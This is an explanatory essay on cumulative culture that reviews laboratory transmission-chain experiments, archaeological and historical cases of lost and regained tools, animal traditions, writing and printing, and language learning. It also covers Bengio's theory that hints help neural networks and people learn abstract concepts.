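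Players worked in groups of six for 72 attempts. In 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone's results. The other 12 groups were partly separated into three pairs. Players in these groups saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts, and then individuals made short visits to other pairs. Six of the fully connected groups found A3 and four found B3, but none found both. Of the partly separated groups, 11 found A3, eight found B3, and seven found both. If separation made no difference, the chance that all seven groups that found both would be partly separated ones is about 1 in 440.

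The fully connected groups were ahead early on. Once somebody found a good ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two attempts, and exploring the other line no longer seemed worthwhile. These groups reached their best remedies after 35 attempts on average. But Derex and Boyd built the game so that progress would require both lines. In an earlier experiment they mention, by Mason and Watts, players searched a map and could jump anywhere on it, and better-connected groups did better. Learning a discovery in the remedy game also took no skill, so isolated pairs ran little risk of forgetting anything. In a real society, small isolated groups lose techniques, and Derex and Boyd suggest that an intermediate level of contact is best.

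### Choosing whom to copy

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, ran a much larger experiment on what happens to good methods that few people discover. Their 3,450 online participants had to put six images into a hidden order. Clicking on two images swapped them if they were in the wrong order, and participants scored more for using fewer comparisons. Each of 20 populations had 12 generations of 15 people. After the first generation, participants could see a sample of eight predecessors and learn from up to three. Participants in only half the populations saw the predecessors' scores before choosing.

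Most people whose method the researchers could identify used one of two algorithms. Selection sort compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on, and always takes 15 comparisons. Gnome sort moves an image back past its neighbours until a comparison produces no swap, then returns to where it left off. It takes five comparisons if the images are already in order and about 11 on average, but users have to remember where they left off and react to each result. In the first generation, 16% of participants used selection sort and 13% used gnome sort.

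Without scores, participants mostly passed on what was easy to learn, and selection sort came to dominate nine of the ten populations. With scores, gnome sort dominated eight of ten. On a scale with a theoretical maximum of 1, average performance in the last four generations was 0.51 in populations with scores and 0.43 in those without, compared with 0.33 for the first generation.

Choice matters so much because it makes newcomers more likely to learn from the few people who use a successful algorithm. Suppose two of the 15 people in a generation use gnome sort. A newcomer who sees a sample of eight has an 80% chance of seeing at least one of them, and visible scores help the newcomer pick that person. Someone who picks three people blindly has a 37% chance of getting a gnome sorter. This extra exposure made up for poor transmission. Of those who learned from a high performer, 65% did not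 become high performers themselves.

Even if learners copy the most successful person, they cannot preserve a strategy that nobody has discovered. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment using a network of paths with gains and losses, in which the best route required taking early losses to reach much larger rewards. The experiment mainly studied strategies that a machine had found, but 600 of its participants were in 15 populations made up only of people. One of the 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others then learned it. The other 14 populations never found it in five generations, although 87% of participants across the whole experiment chose to learn from the highest-scoring person available.

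### One person with the same total time

Improvement along a chain does not show that the chain got further than one person could have. Critics argue that a fair comparison for a chain of four people working 25 minutes each is one person working for 100 minutes, but few experiments have included it.

Experiments that compare chains of learners with individuals who get the same total amount of practice have mostly found no advantage for chains. In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) set up ten chains of eight people who played ten unfamiliar video games. Each player had two lives per game and could leave a written message for the next player. Other people played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average solo player reached the same highest level after about the same number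 of lives. The chains were at a disadvantage because each new player started again from the first level.

Derex and colleagues tested the control itself in 2024, with 570 American students. In their game, players combine six basic resources to discover tools, use the tools to cut logs, and decorate the logs to build a totem pole. A record lists the recipe for every tool found, but players who inherit it must remake the tools before using them. Some students worked in chains of four, with 25 minutes each, and others in groups of two or four. Solo players had either one 50-minute session or four 25-minute sessions on separate days, inheriting their own records each time.

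Scores rose along the chains and were higher in larger groups, as in earlier experiments. But after 100 minutes in total, solo players with four sessions beat the chains by an average of 285 points (95% interval 147 to 423). The solo players had more tools to rebuild than the chain members but did it faster. By their fourth session they needed 3.2 minutes, which left 87% of the session for new discoveries. The fourth person in a chain needed 8.7 minutes, which left 65%. The record listed all the recipes, but it did not pass on practice or include the combinations that had failed.

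Rebuilding took 20% of a chain member's session after one generation and 35% after three. If that share kept rising at the same rate, rebuilding would fill the whole session after about 12 generations and progress would stop. In practice the rise would slow before then, because people with less time to explore add less for others to rebuild.

Derex and colleagues think equal total time favours solo players, who get the full benefit of practice and spend no time working out what somebody else did. They do not conclude that culture fails to help. Groups also waste effort by solving the same problem several times. In groups of four, only 34% of a player's combinations were new to the group, compared with 45% in pairs. Solo players lost their advantage when they worked for 50 minutes without a break. They tried 16% fewer combinations in the second half and scored no better than chains or groups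 with the same total time. Derex and colleagues attribute the drop to falling motivation, though the players who came back on another day had also had time to rest and think.

The right control depends on the question. No one lives ten lifetimes, so a chain that only matches a hypothetical solo learner with ten lifetimes has still achieved something no real person could. The strict control is more relevant to machines, because a program can practise for far longer than a human life and keep all the skill it gains. In this respect it is more like the solo player with four sessions than a chain.

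Thompson and colleagues have some of the best evidence that learning from others has an advantage over solo practice. They gave solo participants 52 trials, as many as four people in successive generations would have had in total. These participants did worse than populations that could choose whom to learn from, but better than populations that could not. The populations still had more practice in total, because they ran for 12 generations, each with 15 people searching at once.

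### What a few hours can show

The tasks in these experiments are small enough for their designers to know the best answer. The totem game contains 142 possible discoveries, and no wheel in the wheel experiment can go much faster than 154 metres per hour. A real craft has no such list, and its practitioners may not know what they are missing. Participants also got an exact score within seconds or minutes, but a cook preparing bitter manioc never gets one. Choosing whom to copy is probably harder outside the laboratory than it was for Thompson's participants.

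The participants had already acquired a great deal of culture. Those in the totem game were 19 years old on average, could read and use a computer, and shared a language with everyone in their chain. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* argues that such experiments can identify what cumulative culture requires in people who are already capable of it. To find out what limits cumulative culture in other species, researchers would also have to vary the tasks, and few have done so.

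The longest chains in these experiments ran for only 12 short generations. Derex and colleagues think experiments cannot test the central claim about human culture, that it exceeds what an isolated person could achieve in a lifetime, because no laboratory can keep a person away from culture for a lifetime and compare the results.

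## Accumulation and loss in archaeology, history and animals

Laboratory transmission chains last a few hours, so evidence about knowledge over centuries has to come from archaeology, historical records and animals that live in groups. This evidence covers real skills and stakes, but several things usually changed at once, and nobody could rerun events to separate their effects.

### Two societies that lost tools

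People walked from mainland Australia to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose over the land bridge, leaving the Tasmanians 200 kilometres from their nearest neighbours. According to Henrich, the Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items when Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century. People on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, boomerangs, nets and shell fishhooks.

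Part of the difference came from loss. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers 7,000 years old, one for every fifteen in layers 4,000 years old, and none in layers younger than about 3,500 years. Some of the bone tools were probably used to make warm clothing. Tasmanians in the historical period wore loose wallaby skins and greased their bodies, while southern mainlanders had snug possum-skin cloaks. About 3,800 years ago, fish bones disappear too, although fish may once have supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. The evidence that Tasmanians stopped eating fish is weaker, because the bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that seal bones continue into later layers and fish bones don't.

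The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost tools much faster. *The Cultural Niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes a group of 100 to 200 people in which an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older members who knew the most. The survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows, fish spears or the long entrance passages that trap heat in a snow house. Without bows they couldn't hunt caribou, and without kayaks they couldn't reach other Inuit who might have taught them again. Their numbers fell until 1862, when travellers from around Baffin Island came across them. The Polar Inuit then quickly relearned what they had lost.

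Henrich attributes Tasmania's losses to a slow decline in skill, whereas the epidemic in Greenland suddenly killed the people who could teach. The Inuit case is better evidence about causes because the tools returned with renewed contact, which makes it hard to argue that people had given up kayaks because they no longer needed them. Tasmania's isolation, by contrast, coincided with large changes in climate and coastline and ended only with colonisation.

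People can sometimes start to recover a lost skill from a surviving object. After European contact, weavers in Tonga lost a technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues report in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (2016) that people have begun to reconstruct it using a tattered specimen in a museum collection.

### Island size and fishing tools

Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, studied whether population size affected the complexity of tools on islands, where it is easier to tell who was in contact with whom. They counted the kinds of fishing and shellfishing tools that ten societies had around the time of early European contact, and the number of parts in each tool. Ridley, a science writer, gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which has one part, and a bamboo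 crab trap with a baited lever, which has 16. The data are included in *loo datasets*, part of the documentation for a Stan statistics package.

| Society | Population | Contact with other islands | Kinds of tool | Average parts per tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malekula | 1,100 | low | 13 | 3.2 |
| Tikopia | 1,500 | low | 22 | 4.7 |
| Santa Cruz | 3,600 | low | 24 | 4.0 |
| Yap | 4,791 | high | 43 | 5.0 |
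| Lau Fiji | 7,400 | high | 33 | 5.0 |
| Trobriand | 8,000 | high | 19 | 4.0 |
| Chuuk | 9,200 | high | 40 | 3.8 |
| Manus | 13,000 | low | 28 | 6.6 |
| Tonga | 17,500 | high | 55 | 5.4 |
| Hawaii | 275,000 | low | 71 | 6.6 |

Among Pacific island societies, a population ten times larger is associated with about 87% more kinds of tool. The correlation between the logarithms of population and number of kinds of tool is 0.80, or 0.72 without Hawaii. Contact with other islands also seems to matter. Manus had more people than Chuuk but less contact, and it had 28 kinds of tool while Chuuk had 40.

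Ten societies are a small sample, and the causation could run the other way, since better fishing tools feed more people. A large island may also have more kinds of coast to fish. Still, the islands show that people with presumably similar minds can leave behind very different sets of tools, so it is risky to infer the intelligence of an extinct population from its artefacts.

### The dispute over population size

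The anthropologist Dwight Read rejects the explanation. In *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity*, he points out that the Polar Inuit and the Angmaksalik Inuit of east Greenland had complex equipment with only a few hundred people each. Across many hunter-gatherer groups, he finds that the complexity of tools depends on risk combined with how often people move in a year, not on population. Risk might matter partly because specialised gear is worth making where a failed hunt can mean starvation.

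The Polar Inuit kept building kayaks despite their very small population, until an epidemic left them unable to build any. This fits the view that small groups are vulnerable to losing complex skills, but not the stronger view that they can't sustain such skills at all.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argue in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that Tasmania isn't a case of declining complexity. Bone points are the only artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person breaks a long bone and rubs the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which are all harder to make. They also passed on a large body of songs, dances and stories.

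Vaesen and colleagues then looked for studies that compared population size with at least one rival explanation, and found eight. Two supported population size, while four found that only environmental risk was related to complexity. Even the two positive results may reflect specialisation, because larger societies can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who get more practice.

Henrich and colleagues replied that most of the negative studies measured the wrong thing. The theory is about how many people share knowledge, and a census of one community doesn't measure that if its members trade and marry across a region. One dataset counted nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate cases, although the Shoshone intermarried and held rituals together. The population figures were also poor. For 15 communities with reliable counts, the source behind most of the negative results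 matched the count only once. It listed 360 North Foothills Yokuts instead of 3,900. Several of the six negative studies reused the same or very similar data, and one didn't test the idea. Henrich and colleagues left Tasmania for a separate paper.

These faults in the negative studies are serious, but they don't make the studies evidence for the theory. If the relevant population is everyone who shares knowledge, and nobody has measured it, a supporter can dismiss almost any negative result. The theory needs more cases like Oceania, where researchers can estimate contact independently of the tools.

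Results also differ between farmers and foragers. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types among 40 farming and herding groups, and for 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. Risk explained no additional variation. Among hunter-gatherers, risk has usually been the better predictor. A review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, concluded that more than two-thirds of all tests fail to support the population hypothesis. Perhaps foragers' networks are so wide that the size of a local group matters little. Population size probably matters for isolated societies, but it is a poor general explanation of why some peoples had more elaborate tools than others.

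### When tools became too complex for one inventor

The archaeological record is also the only direct evidence of when cumulative culture began. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, counted the distinct steps in the methods people used to make stone tools. To estimate how many steps a lone inventor could manage, they used the tools of other primates, experiments in which inexperienced people tried to make stone tools, and stones flaked at random. They put the limit at about six steps.

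Until 1.8 million years ago, toolmakers used one to six steps to make a tool. From then until about 600,000 years ago they used four to seven, barely outside the earlier range. After that, the number rose to between five and 18. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) notes that hearths, controlled fire and hafted tools (stone blades fixed to handles) also come from the Middle Pleistocene, which ran from about 770,000 to 130,000 years ago. If cumulative culture began near the start of that period, the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans may already have had it before they separated.

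The method probably dates the change too late. Wood, hide and plant fibre rot, so a society could have had elaborate traps and bindings while its stone tools stayed simple. The inexperienced toolmakers were also modern adults who had grown up among manufactured objects, so an early human working alone might have managed fewer steps. On the other hand, complexity is only indirect evidence of copying.

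Archaeologists disagree about how much early toolmakers learned from one another. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, the simple flakes and cores that are among the oldest stone tools. They found none long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill. Unbroken teaching would produce such a record, but so would repeated rediscovery. Claudio Tennie and co-authors (2016) think early stone tools may have been simple enough to rediscover. They propose the Island Test, a thought experiment about whether somebody who had never seen a tool could invent it alone on an island.

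Handaxes are harder to explain because people made them in broadly similar forms for more than a million years. *The acheulean handaxe* suggests that making them was not a fully cultural skill and may have been partly inherited, like a bird's song. Tools changed much faster after handaxes disappeared, 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. If people learned to make the old and new tools in the same way, something else must explain the faster change.

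One answer is that the way people learned had changed. In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) scored 103 cultural traits from the past 3.3 million years, ranging from stone tools to symbolic burials, on how people probably passed them on. Each trait has about 19 scores, nearly 2,000 in total, which cover whether a learner had to be close to the teacher, whether learning took one session or several stages, and whether knowledge passed from one person to another or within a group.

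The scores suggest a gradual change with two important dates. By 600,000 years ago, people were probably teaching with gestures and possibly an early form of language, which agrees with Paige and Perreault's date. *Learning to Learn*, a summary from d'Errico's research centre, SapienCE, describes a tipping point between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, when forms of transmission closely tied to modern language and behaviour appeared.

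Nobody can observe teaching in extinct populations, so the study's scores are judgements based on experiments, living peoples and animals. Researchers who see a complicated object tend to conclude that someone had to teach others how to make it, so teaching and complexity would rise together in the data even if teaching had begun much earlier. The study describes what each technique would demand of a learner in more detail than a count of steps can, but it can't show that better teaching caused the later acceleration.

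### Traditions and accumulation in other animals

Animals have traditions, but not every difference in behaviour between groups is a tradition. Heyes gives the example of rats on the banks of the Po in Italy, where some groups dive for molluscs and others don't. Bennett Galef's research suggested that the diving groups had little else to eat, so the difference may not be the local custom it first appeared to be. The evidence for tradition is stronger in coral reef fish, which learn where to mate from one another and use the same sites for generations, and in songbirds, which have regional dialects.

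Pigeons can improve on routes they learn from other pigeons. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro released a homing pigeon 12 times from the same place, then paired it with an inexperienced bird for 12 more flights. They replaced the more experienced bird with a new one and continued this way until the fifth generation. Routes kept getting more direct. Birds that flew alone or in unchanging pairs for the same total of 60 flights soon stopped improving. But improvement had a fixed limit, because a route home can't be shorter than a straight line.

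Two experiments published in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they don't work out alone. In one, Alice Bridges, Lars Chittka and colleagues gave bumblebees a box with sugar solution inside. Bees had to push one tab out of the way, for no reward, before they could push a second tab and reach the sugar. None managed it alone, even with up to 24 days of access, which is a large part of a worker bee's life. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. A third of the untrained bees paired with a demonstrator then learned both steps without that extra reward.

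Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to hold a drawer open while putting a ball into it. For three months, none succeeded. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill.

These results count against the claim that only humans can learn from others what they fail to invent themselves. But in both cases people supplied the invention, and no animal improved on it. Three months is also much less than a chimpanzee's lifetime.

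Evidence from wild chimpanzees comes closer to accumulation. In 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram, Andrea Migliano and colleagues compared genetic evidence of past migration with foraging behaviour at 35 sites across Africa. They distinguished behaviours that need no tool, one simple tool, or a set of tools. Some chimpanzees in the Congo region, for example, dig a tunnel to a termite nest with a strong stick, then fray the end of a plant stem and fish the termites out with it. Distant populations were most likely to share complex toolsets if migration had linked them. This suggests that toolsets developed in steps and spread between groups, probably with females, who move to a new group when they mature. An earlier study, cited by Henrich and colleagues, found that chimpanzee groups with more females had more cultural traits, while the number of males made no difference. However, related populations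 may also share habitats or inherited tendencies, so the migration evidence is not conclusive.

Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman conclude from such cases, in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), that the usual account of human uniqueness is wrong because other species also have accumulation and accurate transmission. A young leafcutter ant queen, for instance, carries a piece of her mother's fungus garden when she founds a colony, and the crop has changed over millions of years. They argue that other species can pass on only a limited range of things, and that their traditions improve for a while and then stop. Morgan and Feldman suggest that people can go further because they can plan and remember long sequences of actions that contain smaller goals.

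The proposal explains why chimpanzees have toolsets but no workshops. It is harder to test than the older one, because a tradition that has stopped improving looks the same as one that is between improvements. Early human handaxes changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, so by that measure early humans look much like other animals. Human culture may have become open-ended long after it became cumulative. The effects of culture are easier to see after people began moving into new environments. *Niche Construction, Cumulative Culture, and the Social Transmission of Expertise* notes that people occupied most or all of Sahul, the continent that joined Australia and New Guinea, within a few thousand years of arriving. Perreault (2026), in *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, estimates that cultural evolution made this kind of expansion more than a hundred times faster.

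### Writing and printing

Before writing, a society could keep only what its living members remembered or what someone could work out from an object. Writing appeared in Mesopotamia shortly before 3000 BCE, at first mainly for accounts. One of its clearest effects on knowledge is in astronomy. Babylonian scribes kept regular records of the sky from at least the seventh century BCE to the first. Jupiter returns to nearly the same positions on the same dates after 83 years, and Saturn after 59. Few observers lived long enough to see one such cycle, let alone compare two. With written records, the scribes could predict a planet's position by looking up where it had been one cycle earlier.

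Written knowledge still depends on people who can read it. When the palaces of Mycenaean Greece collapsed around 1200 BCE, their script, Linear B, went out of use, and Greeks had no writing for roughly 400 years. The clay tablets survived, but nobody could read them until Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952.

Written works also need enough copies to survive. In 2022, Mike Kestemont and colleagues estimated the loss of medieval heroic and chivalric fiction with a method that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They estimated that there were originally about 1,170 works in 40,600 manuscripts, of which 799 works and 3,648 manuscripts survive. So 68% of the works survive in 9% of the copies. If every work had had the average 35 copies and each copy had survived independently, only about 4% of works would have been lost. The estimated loss is 32%, because many works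 had just a few copies, and a fire or the closure of a monastery could destroy several at once.

Printing made copies cheap. Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimate that western Europeans produced about 5 million manuscripts in the fifteenth century, and that printers made 12.6 million books between 1454 and 1500 and 79 million in the next fifty years. Printing also reduced the number of steps at which errors could enter. A hand-copied book might come at the end of a long series of copies, while every book in a printed edition came from the same type. The historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in 1979 that this let scholars in different cities compare the same tables and report mistakes for the next edition. Adrian Johns objected in 1998 that early printed books were often pirated and full of errors, so readers had to learn which printers to trust.

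It is hard to measure how much of the later growth of knowledge came from printing. Jeremiah Dittmar (2011) found that European cities with a press by 1500 grew about 60% faster over the next century than similar cities without one, and that they had not been growing faster before. He also used distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg worked, to separate the effect of the press from other causes of growth. But he measured population, which can grow because of trade and jobs as well as knowledge.

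A more recent case, closer to an experiment, comes from the Second World War, when the United States government allowed American publishers to reprint German science books without the owners' permission. This made the books cheaper. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser compared the German books with Swiss books, whose copyrights remained in force. Scientists cited the German books considerably more after the change. Much of the increase came from scientists at less wealthy institutions, who had had less access to the books.

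## What language carries and what it leaves out

Writing and printing preserve only what somebody has put into words, but words can convey much that a demonstration can't. A pupil watching someone perform one action on one object has to guess which details matter. A speaker can describe an animal that isn't there, state a rule that covers cases neither person has met, or warn the listener about a mistake. Failures are especially hard to pass on without language. In Derex and colleagues' totem-pole game, players inherited every working recipe but no list of the combinations that had failed, so they could try those again.

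### Teaching a manual skill

To knock a sharp flake off a stone core, a toolmaker hits the core near its edge with a hammerstone. In *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015) had 184 students at St Andrews learn this in chains, each starting with a trained tutor. After a five-minute lesson, each student made as many good flakes as possible from one core, then taught the next person. The table gives estimates for the first student in a chain under five kinds of teaching, each adding something to the one above it.

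| What the pupil got | Total flake quality (score) | Usable share of flakes | Usable flakes per 100 blows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tutor's finished flakes | 13.0 | 55% | 3 |
| A view of the tutor at work | 15.7 | 58% | 4 |
| Slower demonstrations and help with grip | 15.4 | 72% | 6 |
| Gestures | 19.8 | 72% | 7 |
| Speech | 23.6 | 73% | 10 |

Watching a tutor was hardly better than studying finished flakes, probably because the blow is too quick for students to see where and at what angle it lands. Students whose tutors could speak did best. These tutors talked about the platform angle, for example, the angle between the surface they strike and the side of the core. The term draws attention to a detail that an observer would miss, and students can use it when they teach others.

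The advantage faded, and by the fifth student results were about the same under every kind of teaching. Students kept telling one another to strike near the edge, but correct advice about the angle soon disappeared. Morgan and colleagues blame the short lessons, since real apprentices practise for years between bouts of instruction. They also accept that the five groups might have become equally skilled with enough time.

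In this experiment, the tutors who could speak could also point and demonstrate. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, tested speech and gesture separately and together with 71 students. Students made an average of 3.3 usable flakes with speech alone, 4.3 with no instruction, 5.8 with gesture alone and 5.6 with both. The difference between speech alone and no instruction was not statistically significant on any of four measures, although the students who had heard advice were more satisfied with their teaching. Adding speech to gesture brought no significant gain either. The groups were small, with only 11 students getting both, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The two experiments suggest that words help beginners learn a manual skill mainly when they can see what the words refer to.

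### Written advice between players

Video games depend less on manual skill. In Tessler and colleagues' chains, players received only a written message from their predecessors, and they learned about as efficiently as solo players with unlimited lives. Each player could edit the message before passing it on. The typical message grew from two sentences in the first generation to six in the eighth, and players who did well changed the message they inherited more than players who did badly.

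Early messages mostly described how the objects behaved, what to do and what to avoid. Later players added more general strategies, such as not getting trapped. Players got further after reading specific statements about how a game worked or which moves to make. Message length made no difference beyond that, and admissions of ignorance didn't clearly help. These findings are correlations. A language model sorted the sentences into types, with about 79% accuracy.

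Some players failed at the first level of a game that their predecessor had finished. They often left most of the message unchanged, and the next player could finish the game. In the stone-flaking chains, by contrast, a student who misunderstood the advice had nothing better to pass on. Writing lets knowledge reach later learners even when someone in between hasn't learned it. But Tessler and colleagues had no chains without messages, so their experiment doesn't measure how much players would have learned by watching one another.

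### Bengio's theory of hints

Why should a few sentences save so much trial and error? The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, proposed an answer in *Evolving Culture vs Local Minima* (2012). It starts from how such a network learns. A deep network has many layers, and each layer computes features from the layer below, so that detectors for edges can feed detectors for shapes and then for faces. Training changes the connection strengths *θ* in small steps:

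*θ* ← *θ* − *αg*

Here *g* is an estimate of how the error changes as each strength increases, and *α* is a small step size. The procedure can end in a local minimum, where every small change to the strengths increases the error, although very different strengths would give a much lower error. Bengio also counts points where a learner merely stops improving in practice, and calls them effective local minima.

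Bengio's evidence came from experiments with artificial networks. When he and his colleagues trained all the layers together from random connection strengths, adding layers could make the results worse. Networks did better if each layer first learned separately to represent its own input, and they found solutions that no randomly started network did. Bengio suspected that brains have the same difficulty, and that one person is therefore unlikely to discover very abstract concepts alone. Genes can't have supplied concepts that are only a few centuries old, so people must learn them from others.

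Other people do this, in his account, by naming things. Two people look at the same scene and one of them says a word. The listener's brain tries to predict such words, which requires features that distinguish scenes where the word fits from scenes where it doesn't. This pushes the upper layers of the listener's network towards the speaker's concept without copying the speaker's connections. Teachers can also help by starting with easy examples.

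New concepts come partly from recombining old ones. Suppose a solution has two parts, and a random guess at either part is right once in a thousand times. Guessing both together takes about a million attempts, but finding them separately and then combining them takes about two thousand. This shortcut works only if somebody can recognise that one part is good without having the other, and Bengio concedes that ideas are rarely so independent of each other.

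Later research, some of it by Bengio himself, weakened the premise about local minima. In 2011 he, Xavier Glorot and Antoine Bordes had already found that with a simpler type of artificial nerve cell, networks trained on plenty of labelled examples no longer needed each layer to be trained separately. In 2014 Yann Dauphin, Bengio and others argued that a network with millions of connections has few bad local minima. A level point is the bottom of a valley only if the ground curves upwards from it in every direction. If a coin toss decided the curve in each direction, the chance of this with just 100 directions would be about 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. Real curvatures aren't coin tosses, but the theory and experiments suggested that most level points are saddle points, which slow a learner without trapping it, and that most valleys are nearly as deep as the deepest.

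In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft showed that a 56-layer image classifier made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the training images. They then added connections that let signals skip layers, and could train networks of 152 layers. The difficulty Bengio described was real, but engineers could get around it without hints by changing the network's design.

Hints still help a great deal when a task takes several unseen steps to reach one answer. Çağlar Gülçehre and Bengio tested this with pictures that each contained three small shapes, and a network had to report whether all three were the same kind. Standard methods did no better than chance on new pictures. A network that also learned from labels identifying each shape solved the task. Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber reported a similar result for arithmetic in 2024. A small language model trained only on questions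 and answers couldn't multiply numbers longer than four digits. When the researchers first trained it on written working and then gradually removed that working, it multiplied nine-digit numbers without written steps, with up to 99% accuracy.

These results support a narrower theory than Bengio's. Networks that learn alone can fail to find intermediate ideas that a few hints make easy to learn, but they don't generally get stuck. Whether this applies to people depends on whether brains also learn by small steps that reduce error. Bengio argues that they do, mainly on the grounds that connections between nerve cells seem to change gradually.

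### How learners reshape a language

Languages change as people pass them on. In iterated learning, each person learns from the behaviour of somebody who learned in the same way. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) started with 27 pictures that combined three shapes, three colours and three movements, and gave each a random made-up word. The first participant studied 14 of the words and then typed a word for each of the 27 pictures. The next participant learned from those answers. No participant guessed that they were part of a chain, and many didn't notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

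After ten generations, the languages in four separate chains had shrunk from 27 words each to 2, 4, 5 and 4. In one of them, *tuge* meant anything moving horizontally and *poi* anything spiralling, while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. Participants could correctly name pictures they hadn't seen before, but the language had become easy to learn because its words no longer distinguished most of the pictures.

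In a second experiment, the researchers removed ambiguous words from each participant's training without telling them, to simulate the need to be understood. The final languages kept between 12 and 23 words. One chain developed words with three parts, for colour, shape and movement, with one exception. A language like this has nine parts to learn instead of 27 unrelated words, and a random selection of 14 pictures includes all nine features more than 99.8% of the time. Anyone who has learned the parts can produce words they have never seen, just as people can use a finite vocabulary to describe new things.

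All the participants already spoke a language that builds meanings out of parts. Kirby and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because participants of the same kind produced vague words in one experiment and structured words in the other. That shows that the pressure to be unambiguous matters, but not that people without such a language would find the same solution. Structure may also help listeners. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes and found that word-like and phrase-like units appear when the past and future of a message share as little information as possible. In real languages, the amount of shared information is also low.

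*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves where a chain of learners ends up if each one reasons by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Each learner starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each possible language before seeing any evidence. The prior need not be innate, because it represents anything that makes one language easier to adopt than another, including limits on memory.

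Suppose there are two languages, A and B, with different words for everything. A learner hears one word from one speaker, speakers use the wrong word 5% of the time, and the prior gives A a probability of 0.6. After hearing a word of A, the learner gives A the probability

0.95 × 0.6 / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4) ≈ 0.966

and after hearing a word of B, 0.073. The learner then adopts a language at random with these probabilities. A pupil of a B speaker therefore ends up speaking A with probability 0.95 × 0.073 + 0.05 × 0.966, or about 0.118. A pupil of an A speaker ends up speaking B with probability 0.079. In the long run the share of learners who speak A is

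0.118 / (0.118 + 0.079) ≈ 0.60

which is exactly the prior. If the chain starts with a B speaker, the tenth learner has a 53% chance of speaking A and the twentieth 59%. Hearing three words instead of one slows the drift a great deal, so that halving the remaining distance takes about 24 generations instead of three, but the end point is the same. The first speaker's language is one piece of evidence, whereas the prior acts again on every learner. In the terms of cultural attraction theory, the prior works as the attractor.

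Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, confirmed the prediction with chains of people who each learned a relationship between two quantities and passed on their own estimates to the next person. Most chains ended with a straight rising line, whatever relationship they started with.

The result depends on how learners choose a language. If they always adopt the most probable one instead of choosing at random, transmission can turn a weak preference into a nearly universal rule, a possibility that *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* explores. The result also depends on how many people each learner hears. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, used the same prior of 0.6 and error rate of 5%, with three words per learner. When all three words came from one speaker, 60% of the population ended up with the favoured language. When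 each word came from a separately chosen speaker, about 98% did, provided that at least 45% had spoken it at the start. If fewer had, the other language became dominant. Smith's learners had to settle on one language even when they heard a mixture, which real children need not do.

Griffiths and Kalish's learners also never compare what they hear with the world. Traditions that nobody tests are the closest real case, and they should drift towards whatever people find easy to believe. Boat builders test their boats at sea, which limits how far their methods can drift.

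### Thirty-nine bits a second

Speech is a narrow channel. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019, and according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a syllable carries between 5 and 8 bits depending on the language. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, so the rate is about 39 bits a second in all of them. Someone who hears four hours of speech a day for 20 years therefore receives

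39 × 14,400 seconds × 7,305 days ≈ 4.1 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits

or about 0.5 gigabytes, somewhat less than the capacity of the human genome. This is probably too high, because listeners can predict much of what they hear from the context. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that a letter of English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits for a reader who knows the preceding text. At 150 words a minute, that would reduce the total to between 0.1 and 0.25 gigabytes.

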